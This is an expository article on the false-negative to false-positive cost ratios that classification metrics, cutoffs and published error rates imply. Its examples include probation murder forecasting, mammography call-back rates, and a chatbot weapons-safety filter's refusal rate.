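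The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, another measure of how well scores separate two classes, implies the same cost ratio. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) applies it to card payments with 1,000 legitimate transactions for each fraudulent one, where it treats a missed fraud as 1,000 times as costly as a false alarm. This ratio correctly makes a missed fraud the worse error, since a false alarm may lead to one phone call and a missed fraud to the loss of thousands of dollars, but it is correct only because fraud happens to be costly as well as rare.

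Baygin and colleagues list balanced accuracy among the metrics that stay fixed when only the base rate changes. A test that detects 80% of positive cases and clears 90% of negative ones scores 0.85 at any base rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, it raises about 125 false alarms for each case it finds. The score stays at 0.85 despite these false alarms because, at that base rate, balanced accuracy counts one missed case as heavily as 999 false alarms. The same applies to chatbot tests that average a score on harmful requests with one on harmless requests.

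### F1

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the true-positive rate and precision, the share of flagged cases that are positive:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Write D for the denominator. It also equals P + TP + FP, so finding one more positive case adds 2 to the numerator and 1 to D, which raises F1 by about (2 − F1)/D. Removing one false positive lowers D by 1 and raises F1 by about F1/D. With F* for the best F1 score the model can reach,

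r = (2 − F*)/F* and t = F*/2

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this result for the threshold, which means that r depends on how good the model is. A perfect model has F* = 1 and r = 1. For a useless model that gives everyone the same score, Lipton and colleagues show that the best policy is to flag every case, and the formula then gives r = 1/π, or 100 at a 1% base rate. A worse model therefore flags cases more readily. Because r cannot fall below 1, F1 is the wrong metric wherever a false alarm is worse than a miss.

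The ratio also depends on which other cases are in the data. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a case with a probability of 10% counts as positive if it is the most likely one in its batch. If every other case in a large batch has a probability of 50%, F* is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the same case counts as negative. The ratio is at least 9 in the first batch and about 2 in the second.

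This can do harm when a developer averages F1 over many labels. Lipton and colleagues studied tagging biomedical articles with a vocabulary of 26,853 terms. If the system has lost the features that predict a rare term, the cutoff that maximises the term's F1 makes the system assign it frequently, with almost no information about which articles it belongs to.

Some developers use F-beta, which gives more weight to finding positive cases. The same steps give r = (1 + β² − F*)/F*, so a best F2 score of 0.5 implies a ratio of 9.

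### Fixed budgets and detection targets

Instead of maximising a metric, an operator may set a limit, such as flagging at most 5% of negative cases. The resulting ratio depends on the slope of the ROC curve at that point:

r = (1 − π)/(π·slope)

The slope is also the likelihood ratio of a case at the cutoff. Replacing the old model with a better one moves most positive cases well above the cutoff and leaves fewer near it. A borderline case is then less likely to be positive, so acting on it makes sense only at a higher r.

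A target for the true-positive rate has a similar defect. Van Calster and colleagues write that requiring a test to find at least 90% of cancers, though it sounds reasonable, could lead to very different decision thresholds depending on the test's false-positive rate and the prevalence of the disease.

### One model under five rules

In this example, 1% of the population is positive. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for negative cases and 2 for positive cases, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. The likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x−2), so a cutoff at x encodes r = 99·e^(2−2x). The last two columns show the results for 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are positive.

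| Rule for choosing the cutoff | Score cutoff | Risk threshold t | r | Positives found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 3.30 | 50% | 1 | 97 | 48 |
| Highest F1 (F* = 0.321) | 2.47 | 16% | 5.2 | 319 | 668 |
| False-positive rate of 5% | 1.64 | 3.5% | 27 | 639 | 4,950 |
| Highest Youden's index or balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 1% | 99 | 841 | 15,700 |
| True-positive rate of 90% | 0.72 | 0.6% | 174 | 900 | 23,400 |

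All five systems use the same model, and any of the five rules could appear in a methods section without further comment. The next table shows what happens to r when the developer reapplies each rule in two cases: a better model raises the mean score of positive cases from 2 to 3, or the original model is used where 10% of cases are positive.

| Rule | Original | Better model | Base rate of 10% |
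|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest F1 | 5.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| False-positive rate of 5% | 27 | 64 | 2.5 |
| Highest Youden's index or balanced accuracy | 99 | 99 | 9 |
| True-positive rate of 90% | 174 | 51 | 16 |

Switching to the better model raises the ratio under the false-positive budget and lowers it under F1 and the detection target. A hospital that upgrades its software and keeps its 5% false-positive budget would more than double the implied cost of a miss without anyone deciding to.

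With correct probabilities, setting the decision threshold equal to the prevalence maximises Youden's index but not, in general, F1. Van Calster and colleagues say it maximises both, which conflicts with Lipton and colleagues' theorem. In this example, a threshold equal to the 1% prevalence gives an F1 score of 0.096, compared with 0.321 at the 16% threshold derived from the theorem.

An auditor also needs to know the base rate in the data used for tuning. Suppose a developer maximises F1 for the original model on a sample that is half positive. F* is then 0.84, and the formula gives r = 1.4. If the system is then used where 1% of cases are positive, the same cutoff encodes a ratio of about 136, because the odds that a borderline case is positive fall by a factor of 99. An auditor who takes F* from a published paper without this correction will be wrong by the same factor.

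Metrics are also used to choose between finished classifiers. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) compare two on 100 cases, 20 of them positive. The first labels every case negative and has an accuracy of 80%. The second finds 15 of the positives but raises 30 false alarms, so its accuracy is 65%. Choosing the first avoids 30 false alarms but adds 15 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss costs less than twice as much as a false alarm (r < 2). At r = 9, the total error cost is 180 for the first classifier and 75 for the second, in units of one false alarm.

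### The dispute over the area under the curve

The AUROC needs no cutoff, so it seems to avoid the question of costs. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that it answers the question in a way that makes no sense. He imagined an operator who learns the costs and then sets the best cutoff for them. Scale the two costs to add up to 1, so that a false positive costs t and a false negative 1 − t. The expected loss per case is then

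L(t) = t·(1 − π)·FPR + (1 − t)·π·(1 − TPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates at the best cutoff for t. Someone who doesn't know the costs can average L(t) over the values that seem plausible. Hand proved that if the weights in this average follow the model's own distribution of risks across the population, the result is

average loss = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

Ranking models by AUROC is the same as ranking them by average loss, with the cost ratios weighted differently for each model. Hand likens this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers. The harm of a missed cancer relative to a needless operation depends on the patients, not on which software made the prediction.

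At the 1% base rate, the original model in the example above gives 43% of people a risk so low that only a ratio above 1,000 would justify acting, and the better model gives 76% of people such a risk. Comparing the models by AUROC therefore puts 43% of the weight on ratios above 1,000 for the original model and 76% for the better one, although hardly anyone would defend such a ratio for most decisions.

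Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. He proposed weighting the values of t by the Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump centred on t = 0.5, because equal weights would treat extreme costs as seriously as moderate ones. H is 1 minus the ratio of the model's average loss to that of a model with no discrimination, so it runs from 0 to 1. Hand advised researchers who know more about the costs to use their own distribution and report the standard version beside it.

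The standard weighting is hard to defend for rare conditions because it puts half its weight on ratios below 1. After hearing from users whose positive cases made up 2.4% and 0.032% of their data, Hand and Anagnostopoulos proposed a new default in 2012, Beta(1 + π, 2 − π), which peaks at t = π and so makes the ratio implied by Youden's index the most likely one again. The distribution is also very wide. At a 1% base rate it peaks at a ratio of 99, yet about half of its weight lies on ratios below 2.5. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) describe the H-measure as widely adopted and still answer users' questions about how to choose the weights.

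Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that operators always find the best cutoff. They consider this too optimistic, because the best cutoff on one dataset may not be the best on the next. In their version, every value of t is equally likely, and the operator sets the cutoff to the score of a randomly chosen case, whatever the costs. If the costs now add up to 2, the expected loss is

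2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + [π² + (1 − π)²]/2

The weights no longer depend on the model, and the loss still falls linearly as AUROC rises. Flach and colleagues add that the H-measure is a variation on the older area under the cost curve, and that its Beta(2,2) weights are no less arbitrary than equal weights.

Both derivations are correct, but they describe different operators. The second operator is a strange one who picks cutoffs at random, so even perfect ranking helps little. At a 1% base rate, the formula gives a loss of 0.500 for a useless model and 0.490 for a perfect one. Hand's objection therefore stands for anyone who sets cutoffs with costs in mind, as a hospital or bank would want to. As Flach and colleagues stress, this objection doesn't apply to the AUROC as a measure of ranking, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting the AUROC for that purpose.

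Choosing between models by the area under their ROC curves is risky when the curves cross, because the model with the larger area may be worse at the cost ratio that matters. Hand cites a comparison of classifiers on ten datasets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best at every cutoff.

### What researchers report, and metrics that state the ratio

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) report the share of papers with binary classifiers that used each metric. They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to screen 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences.

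| Conference | Accuracy | AUROC | Area under the precision–recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | 55.8% | less common than accuracy | 8.7% |
| FAccT (fairness and accountability) | 61.3% | less common than accuracy | 2.9% |
| CHIL (health) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 27.7% |

A stronger model confirmed the pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers. The large gaps are probably real, but the small percentages could easily be wrong. A paper that reports accuracy may not have used it to choose a cutoff, so the survey is better evidence of the ratios researchers use to judge classifiers than of the ratios their systems encode.

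Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a metric by asking whether each case can be decided separately or a quota links them, and whether anyone knows the threshold in advance. They think most real decisions are separate and have an uncertain threshold. For these they favour the Brier score, which amounts to an average of L(t) with equal weight on every t, or log loss, which puts more weight on extreme values of t.

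Weighting every threshold equally is still a poor match for most decisions, so they also propose a version limited to a plausible range of thresholds. The user moves every predicted risk outside the range to its nearest end and calculates the Brier score. The user then does the same with the true labels, which are 0 or 1, and subtracts the result from the first score. Dividing the difference by the width of the range gives the bounded score. The method needs outputs on a probability scale and assumes that the cost of a false negative is the same across the range.

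One test of the bounded Brier score used breast cancer prevention, where proposed risk thresholds for offering tamoxifen run from 1.66% to 3%, equivalent to ratios of false-negative to false-positive cost from 59 down to 32. A model trained with a 2% threshold in mind had the worst log loss over all thresholds, at 0.193 against 0.155 or 0.156 for the other three, and selecting by AUROC would also have led to a different model. Within the proposed range, however, it had the best bounded Brier score of the four, at 0.00055 against 0.00066.

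When the cost ratio r is known, Lombardo and colleagues propose a weighted accuracy that counts each positive case r times as much as a negative one. If errors cost the same for every case within a class, this metric ranks classifiers by their total cost. In their example with a ratio of 9, the classifier that never acts scores 31% and the other classifier scores 71%.

The guidance from Van Calster and colleagues for medical prediction models goes further and advises against choosing a threshold by any statistical measure. Doctors should first settle the threshold on medical grounds. Researchers should then report the AUROC, a calibration plot, the distribution of predicted risks in each group, and a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit:

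net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n)·t/(1 − t) = TP/n − FP/(n·r)

In a review of 32 measures, only F1 failed both of the review's tests. The first was whether correct probabilities give the best expected score, and the second was whether the measure either leaves costs out or handles them properly. For the ADNEX ovarian cancer model at an error-cost ratio of 9, net benefit is 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery.

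They also show how a fixed metric can mislead. Recalibrating ADNEX, which understated the risks in their data, improved its probabilities. At the 10% threshold, the recalibrated model found more cancers but also flagged more benign tumours, and nearly all the summary measures of classification, including accuracy and F1, became clearly worse. Net benefit avoids this problem because its formula includes r. A paper that reports net benefit at a 10% threshold therefore declares a ratio of 9, which an auditor can compare with the cutoff in the software.

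## Reading the ratio from a deployed system's error rates

Outsiders seldom learn a deployed system's cutoff, its class weights or the metric its developers tuned it for, but they can more often find out how many errors it makes. A table of error counts limits the encoded ratio to a range, and a full ROC curve can narrow that range considerably.

### Bounds from one table

Suppose a triage tool has assessed 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had an emergency. It sent 80 of those 100 to hospital and missed 20, and it also sent 120 of the other 900. If a needless visit costs 1 and a missed emergency costs r, the tool's errors cost

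FP + r·FN = 120 + 20r

The hospital could replace the tool with either of two rules that ignore the patient entirely. Sending no one would miss every emergency, at a cost of r·(TP + FN). Sending everyone would cause FP + TN needless visits. The tool does at least as well as sending no one if

FP + r·FN ≤ r·(TP + FN), or r ≥ FP/TP

and at least as well as sending everyone if

FP + r·FN ≤ FP + TN, or r ≤ TN/FN

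A decision boundary that is the best one at some ratio must pass both tests at that ratio, so the encoded ratio satisfies

FP/TP ≤ r ≤ TN/FN

For the triage tool, the range runs from 120/80 = 1.5 to 780/20 = 39. Someone who puts the ratio at 1 would do better switching the tool off, and someone who puts it at 50 would do better sending every patient to hospital.

The same bounds follow from the patients' risks. Of the 200 patients the tool sent to hospital, 40% had an emergency, and of the 800 it kept at home, 2.5% did. The risk threshold lies somewhere between these two averages. One table is not enough to locate it more exactly, because the threshold is the risk of a borderline patient and the table contains only group averages. Two hospitals could publish the same four counts even if one had a threshold of 10%, which makes r = 9, and the other had a threshold of 30%, which makes r = 2.3.

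Dividing the upper bound by the lower gives (TP·TN)/(FP·FN). Statisticians call this the diagnostic odds ratio and use it to measure how well a test separates two groups. It is 26 for the triage tool. A more accurate system has a wider range, so its error counts constrain r less.

Many papers report rates instead of counts. The bounds are then

lower = [(1 − π)/π] × FPR/TPR

upper = [(1 − π)/π] × (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)

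where π must be the base rate in use. If researchers measured the same error rates on a test set that was half emergencies, as they might when testing a language model on written triage cases, the counts in that test set would give a range of 0.17 to 4.3. Both bounds would be nine times too low for a hospital where 10% of patients have an emergency.

The lower bound is often easier to obtain because it can be calculated from only the cases that the system flagged. It is also the ratio at which net benefit, the measure that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, equals zero. *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings* (Bushway, 2013) similarly estimates the cost ratio that would justify employers' use of incarceration records in hiring.

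### Forecasting murder in Philadelphia

In the 2000s, Philadelphia's probation and parole department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200 of them. The department wanted to supervise more closely the few who might kill someone, and in 2005 it asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast who they were. In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) trained a random forest on 30,000 cases and tested it on another 33,190. A random forest takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. A positive case was someone charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years, as about 1% of people were.

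Department officials considered missing a murderer a very serious error. A false positive troubled them much less, because it meant extra supervision and services that might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials agreed on a cost ratio of about 10 to 1.

The researchers built this ratio in by changing how many cases of each kind went into the sample for each tree, and found suitable numbers by trial and error. In the training data, the forecasts produced 1,764 false positives and 185 false negatives, or 9.5 false positives for each false negative. Berk and colleagues took this as very close to the 10 to 1 that the department had chosen. The test sample gave similar results:

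| | Charged | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

The lower bound is 2,193/147, or about 15, and the upper bound is 30,652/198, or about 155. The declared ratio of 10 is below this range. At a ratio of 10, the department should have flagged only people with a risk above 9.1%, but the average risk in the flagged group was 6.3%, and the borderline cases must have had an even lower risk. Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since a 95% confidence interval for the lower bound runs from about 13 to 18.

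In a letter to the journal, *The use of cost information when defining critical values for prediction*, Seed (2009) pointed out that having ten times as many false positives as false negatives does not mean that the forecasts use a cost ratio of 10. He showed this by adding up the costs in units of one false positive. The errors in the test sample cost 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173, while flagging no one would have cost only 3,480. Berk and colleagues had presented a logistic regression as a failure because it flagged just two people in 30,000, but its total cost in the training data was 3,211, lower than the random forest's 3,614.

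Seed did not recommend leaving everyone unflagged. He suggested that the department had set its ratio too low. At 15 to 1, the forecasts would do about as well as flagging no one, and at 100 to 1 they would cut the total cost by more than a third. (Seed counted 348 people charged in the test sample, which implies 150 correct forecasts, while the published table has 345 and 147. The difference barely affects the bounds.)

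Seed also described a false positive as holding someone in prison unnecessarily, which was not what happened in Philadelphia. This mistake matters for deciding what the ratio should be, but it doesn't affect his arithmetic.

The outcome data raise a more serious doubt about the bounds. Berk and colleagues note that fewer than half of Philadelphia's murders seemed to lead to an arrest, so some of the "false positives" may have killed someone without being charged. If only half of those who kill or try to are charged, and that share is the same among flagged and unflagged people, there would be 294 true positives, 2,046 false positives, 396 false negatives and 30,454 true negatives. The range would then shift to between 7 and 77, which includes the declared ratio of 10. The forecasts are therefore inconsistent with the department's stated ratio only if charges are a good record of who committed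 these crimes.

### Why error counts are not costs

The ratio r describes the trade-off at the cutoff, but the overall numbers of misses and false alarms also depend on how many easy and hard cases there are, as with the ADNEX ovarian cancer model. So even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy won't necessarily produce ten false alarms for every miss.

The simulated model from the discussion of tuning metrics, with 1,000 positive cases among 100,000 people, makes the gap visible:

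| Encoded ratio r | False positives | False negatives | False positives per false negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 903 | 0.05 |
| 5.2 | 668 | 681 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 4,950 | 361 | 14 |
| 99 | 15,700 | 159 | 99 |
| 174 | 23,400 | 100 | 234 |

The first and last columns agree only in the row where the false-positive rate equals the false-negative rate. Developers can all report meeting a target of ten false positives per false negative and still encode different ratios, because the encoded ratio also depends on the model's accuracy. If positive cases score on average 2 standard deviations above negative ones, moving the cutoff to meet that target encodes a ratio of about 22. The ratio is 37 for a less accurate model, with a gap of 1 standard deviation, and 17 for a more accurate one, with a gap of 3.

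### The same reading in later work

The journal printed Seed's letter in 2010 with a reply from Berk, Sherman and colleagues, *Authors' response*. Researchers continued to read cost ratios from error counts.

Philadelphia's next forecasting tool went into daily use in 2009 and sorted people into high, moderate and low risk. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, report that department leaders again began with a ratio of 10. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise, which was about 15% of its caseload. After several more attempts, the researchers arrived at a model with these results for 119,935 new cases:

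| | Serious new offence | No serious new offence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast high risk | 7,112 | 11,700 |
| Forecast lower risk | 4,468 | 96,655 |

Barnes and Hyatt divide 11,700 by 4,468 and call the result, 2.6, the final cost ratio. They write that each false negative was deemed slightly more than two and a half times as costly as a false positive. The bounds from the same table are 1.6 and 21.6, so the ratio could be 2.6, but it could also be the 10 that the leaders first asked for and believed they had given up. As with the check-ups in Akita, limited staff time determined how many people the tool could flag.

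In *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data*, Kuchibhotla and Berk (2021) tested a model with three possible outcomes: no arrest, arrest for a nonviolent crime, and arrest for a violent crime. For illustration, they supposed that officials considered it five times as bad to forecast no arrest for someone later arrested for violence as to forecast a violent arrest for someone who was not arrested. The model made the first mistake 682 times and the second 3,753 times, or 5.5 times as often. They conclude that one violent offender misclassified as harmless was "worth" about five harmless people misclassified as violent. Among people with one of these two outcomes and one of these two forecasts, the bounds on the cost ratio are 1.4 and 27, so the data are consistent with a ratio of 5 but don't confirm it.

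*An Algorithmic Approach to Forecasting Rare Violent Events*, a 2019 study of repeat violence between intimate partners, also set a target ratio of 10 to 1. Its forecasts of repeat violence were wrong 92% of the time, so the lower bound is 92/8 = 11.5, and the declared ratio is again too low. Its forecasts of no repeat violence were wrong 4% of the time, so the upper bound is 96/4 = 24. The range is narrow because the model was weak. Predicting no repeat violence for everyone would have been wrong only 5% of the time.

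Some officials have asked for a ratio of 1. *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019) describes a model for people released after arraignment. The researchers weighted the data until all "empirical cost ratios" were approximately 1 to 1. With two outcomes, equal numbers of false positives and false negatives mean only that the system flags as many people as there are positive cases. In the simulated example, the two numbers are equal when the encoded ratio is about 5.

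People also make the mistake in the other direction, inferring the relative number of errors from their relative costs. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, a digest of the first Philadelphia study for policymakers, says that the department considered a death worse than needless supervision and was therefore willing to accept more false positives than false negatives. Considering a false negative worse does not imply that false positives should outnumber false negatives. In the simulated example, someone who thinks a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive should choose a cutoff that produces about 300 false positives and 770 false negatives.

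If the people responsible for the decisions help choose the ratio before the model is built, an auditor at least has a declared ratio to check. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), senior officers took part in such a choice for HART, a tool that an English police force uses to forecast serious offending. If officials choose no ratio, the algorithm sets one, as Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021) note in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*. Much the same happens if officials specify error counts instead, because the base rate and the model's accuracy then determine which ratio the system encodes.

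### From the slope of an ROC curve to one ratio

An ROC curve shows how both error rates change when the cutoff moves slightly, which is the information a single table lacks. With a false positive again costing 1, lowering the cutoff a little raises the false-positive rate by a small amount d and the true-positive rate by slope × d, so the average cost per case changes by

(1 − π)·d − r·π·slope·d

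At the best operating point this change is zero, which gives the formula already used for fixed false-positive budgets:

r = (1 − π)/(π × slope)

The bounds from a single table use the same formula, but replace the curve's slope at the operating point with the slopes of two straight lines. The line from the lower left corner of the plot to the operating point gives the lower bound, and the line from the operating point to the upper right corner gives the upper bound. If the curve is smooth and keeps getting flatter, its slope at the operating point must lie between the slopes of these lines.

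Screening programmes often can't draw an ROC curve, because they don't know how many of the people they sent home had the disease. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, give a version that avoids the problem. It plots the share of all women in whom screening finds cancer against the share whom doctors call back for more tests. The slope of this curve is the number of extra cancers found per extra woman called back, and

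slope = 1/(1 + r)

This is the formula for the risk threshold. If calling back 1,000 more women would find 20 more cancers, a borderline woman has a 2% risk of cancer and r is 49. The calculation does not require the base rate.

### What mammography readings imply

Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013), in *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, applied the ROC formula to data from the Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial, a large American study. They assumed that radiologists work at the best point on their curve, so the slope there shows how they weigh a missed cancer against a false alarm. Cancer appeared within a year in 0.59% of cases, and the slope was close to 1. Their preferred estimate of r is 162, plus or minus 14%, which they consider broadly consistent with values others had obtained by different methods.

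A radiologist who maximised Youden's index would also reach a slope of 1. At this base rate, that slope implies an error-cost ratio of 168, whatever the actual harms of cancer and of needless tests. The estimate therefore describes where radiologists set their threshold, but cannot show that they set it by weighing those harms.

The margin of 14% understates the uncertainty. Abbey and colleagues obtained values from 66 to 227 when they made other reasonable choices about the rating scale, how long to wait for a cancer to appear, the mathematical form of the curve and how much of it to fit. A fitted curve can pass close to every data point and still have the wrong slope at the operating point.

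This uncertainty can change a practical decision. Fan and colleagues used r = 162 to judge software that removes low-risk mammograms before a radiologist sees them. In one simulation with American data, the software lowered the true-positive rate from 90.6% to 90.1% and the false-positive rate from 6.5% to 5.8%. At the study's base rate of 0.7%, this trade is worthwhile only if r is below about 200. The software therefore brings a slight gain if r is 162, though Fan and colleagues could not distinguish that gain from chance, and a slight loss if r is 227. Without a slope, the same radiologists' error rates would narrow r only to between about 10 and 1,400.

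Fan and colleagues estimated a ratio of 111 for European screening. They measured the slope of a curve at the 3.2% call-back rate of a Norwegian programme. The curve came from a Dutch study, published in 2005, in which radiologists read film mammograms in a laboratory. The estimate therefore relies on the assumption that the Dutch curve also describes Norwegian radiologists at work.

*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) reports more direct evidence from the ROCS study. In 2019, during ordinary working sessions, 21 Dutch radiologists rated each mammogram on a continuous scale from −100 to 100, with scores above 0 for women they would call back. The researchers later checked which women had developed cancer within two years. Of the 40,829 readings in the final data, 315 were of women with cancer. The radiologists flagged 921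 readings, including 236 of those 315.

These counts alone put the ratio between 685/236 = 2.9 and 39,829/79 = 504. The curve narrows this range greatly. The next table uses van der Waal and colleagues' predictions of how cancer detection would change if radiologists flagged more or fewer women than the current 2.26%.

| Change in the share flagged | Change in cancers found per 1,000 readings | Share of the affected women with cancer | r |
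|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point lower | −0.65 | 6.5% | 14 |
| 0.5 points lower | −0.27 | 5.4% | 17 |
| 0.5 points higher | +0.14 | 2.8% | 35 |
| 1 point higher | +0.29 | 2.9% | 33 |

The curve bends sharply at the radiologists' operating point. The slope implies a ratio of about 17 on one side and about 35 on the other. Any value between them makes the current operating point better than either half-point change, so these data cannot determine r more closely than a factor of two. The bend also makes the operating point easy to defend, because people who disagree about the ratio by a factor of two can agree on where to operate. Where a curve is nearly straight, the slope is easy to measure, but a tiny difference in r moves the best operating point a long way.

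Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that the current operating point seems to optimise the trade-off. It does for someone whose ratio is between about 17 and 35, but someone who considers a missed cancer 60 times as bad as a needless call-back should want radiologists to flag more women. The shape of the curve cannot show which of them is right, and van der Waal and colleagues themselves call the choice of a call-back rate a matter of policy.

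Two features of the data make even the range of 17 to 35 uncertain. The predicted changes of 0.14 and 0.27 per 1,000 correspond to only about 6 and 11 readings with cancer, so chance could explain much of the difference between them. The radiologists also seem to have avoided scores near 0. A radiologist who has already decided not to call a woman back may give little thought to the exact score. Careless scores just below the cutoff would flatten the curve on that side and exaggerate the bend.

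The ROCS estimates are also far below 111. They imply a ratio of about 32 between 2.76% and 3.26% of readings flagged, which is close to the call-back rate that Fan and colleagues used. Van der Waal and colleagues describe their curve as similar to the 2005 curve, and both level off between 2% and 3%. Similar curves can therefore give ratios that differ more than threefold. Part of the gap may come from comparing single readings with a programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

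The ratio of 17 or 35 should not be attributed to individual Dutch radiologists, because the national programme sets a target call-back rate. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening*, the paper on the design of ROCS, explains that the 2005 study led the programme to adopt a target of 2%. The current target is below 2.5%. A radiologist who follows it encodes whatever ratio the curve implies at that rate.

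### A safety filter with one published error rate

Some systems have even less information available than a table of counts. Anthropic has developed a filter that monitors conversations with its Claude chatbots and blocks those that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic. Estimating r also requires the share of attacks the filter catches in ordinary use and the share of exchanges that are attacks.

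The published descriptions differ on what the 0.05% measures. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries, which would make it a false-positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the share of all production traffic that the filter flagged while running in the background, so it would also count any real attacks the filter flagged.

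The table gives the lower bound on r under each reading. The base rates in the first column and the filter's 90% catch rate for attacks are assumptions, not measurements.

| Assumed share of exchanges that are attacks | r if 0.05% of harmless exchanges are refused | r if 0.05% of all exchanges are refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | at least 56 | at least 55 |
| 1 in 10,000 | at least 5.6 | at least 4.6 |
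| 1 in 1,000 | at least 0.6 | impossible |

In the first row, 1 exchange in 100,000 is an attack. Per 100,000 exchanges, the filter catches 0.9 attacks on average and refuses about 50 harmless exchanges, so the lower bound is 50 / 0.9, or about 56. If 1 exchange in 1,000 is an attack, the same filter catches 90 attacks for every 50 harmless exchanges it refuses, and the lower bound falls to about 0.6. The last cell is impossible because the filter would have to catch 90 attacks per 100,000 exchanges while refusing only 50 exchanges in total. With that total, a filter that catches 90% of attacks can face at most about 1 attack in 1,800 exchanges.

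On the reading that counts only harmless exchanges, the upper bounds are about 1,000,000 for the first row and 10,000 for the last. With error rates this low, the upper bound is about 18,000 times the lower bound at any base rate. Almost any view of how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal fits within that range.

Comparing versions of the filter doesn't help much either. The previous version had a refusal rate of 0.38%, which gives a lower bound of about 420 on the cost ratio if 1 exchange in 100,000 is an attack and the filter catches 90% of them. The fall from 420 to 56 doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic now worries less about attacks, because a more accurate filter can refuse fewer harmless exchanges at the same cost ratio.

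Anthropic could supply the missing information by having people review a random sample of the refused exchanges. Dividing the number of harmless exchanges in the sample by the number of real attacks would estimate the lower bound without assuming a base rate or the share of attacks caught. Reviewing exchanges that scored just above or below the cutoff would be even more informative, because the share of real attacks among them approximates the risk threshold.

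## Estimating the ratio from individual decisions and probabilities

An auditor who can see a system's individual decisions can look for the risk at which the system switches from not acting to acting. This gives a single ratio instead of the wide range that error counts allow. The auditor needs a trustworthy probability for each case, but doesn't need to know the cutoff, the class weights or the training data.

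### From ten decisions to a ratio

The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect cases of varying risk, including some near the point where the system probably switches.
2. Obtain the probability that each case is positive.
3. Obtain the system's decision on each case separately, so that neither answer influences the other.
4. Find the probability t at which the decisions switch, and calculate r = (1 − t)/t.

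Suppose a triage tool made these decisions about ten patients:

| Probability of an emergency | 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to hospital? | no | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |

No threshold reproduces all ten decisions, because the tool sent the 12% patient but kept the 15% patient at home. A threshold between 8% and 12% matches nine decisions and gives an r between 7.3 and 11.5. A threshold between 15% and 20% also matches nine and gives an r between 4.0 and 5.7. These ranges would be the same without the patients at 1%, 3%, 5%, 35%, 60% and 90%.

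For a doctor or an ordinary classifier, the probabilities have to come from another source, such as a calibrated statistical model, and the result is the encoded ratio. An auditor can also ask a language model for its own probabilities. The result is then the ratio that would justify the model's decisions if those probabilities were correct. If the model's stated odds are twice the true odds, the recovered ratio is half the encoded ratio.

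### Why clear-cut cases reveal nothing

This problem is called inverse decision theory, and Laidlaw and Russell gave the first statistical analysis of it. One of their examples is a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would quarantine him, whatever they think about public health and personal freedom. If he has some symptoms and no test result, people will disagree, and their decisions show how they weigh the two errors. When every case in a sample has a probability of exactly 0 or 1, any threshold in between fits the decisions equally well, no matter how many such cases the sample contains.

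When there are uncertain cases, the number of decisions needed depends on how many of them lie near the threshold. If the decider is perfectly consistent, any threshold that reproduces her decisions lies between the riskiest case she left alone and the least risky case she acted on. The estimate is therefore within ε of the true threshold once the sample contains one case within ε of it on each side.

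Let D be the density of cases near the threshold, so that a new case falls within ε of it on a given side with probability D·ε. The chance that n cases all miss that side is at most e^(−nDε). To keep the total chance of failure, on either side, below δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (D·ε)

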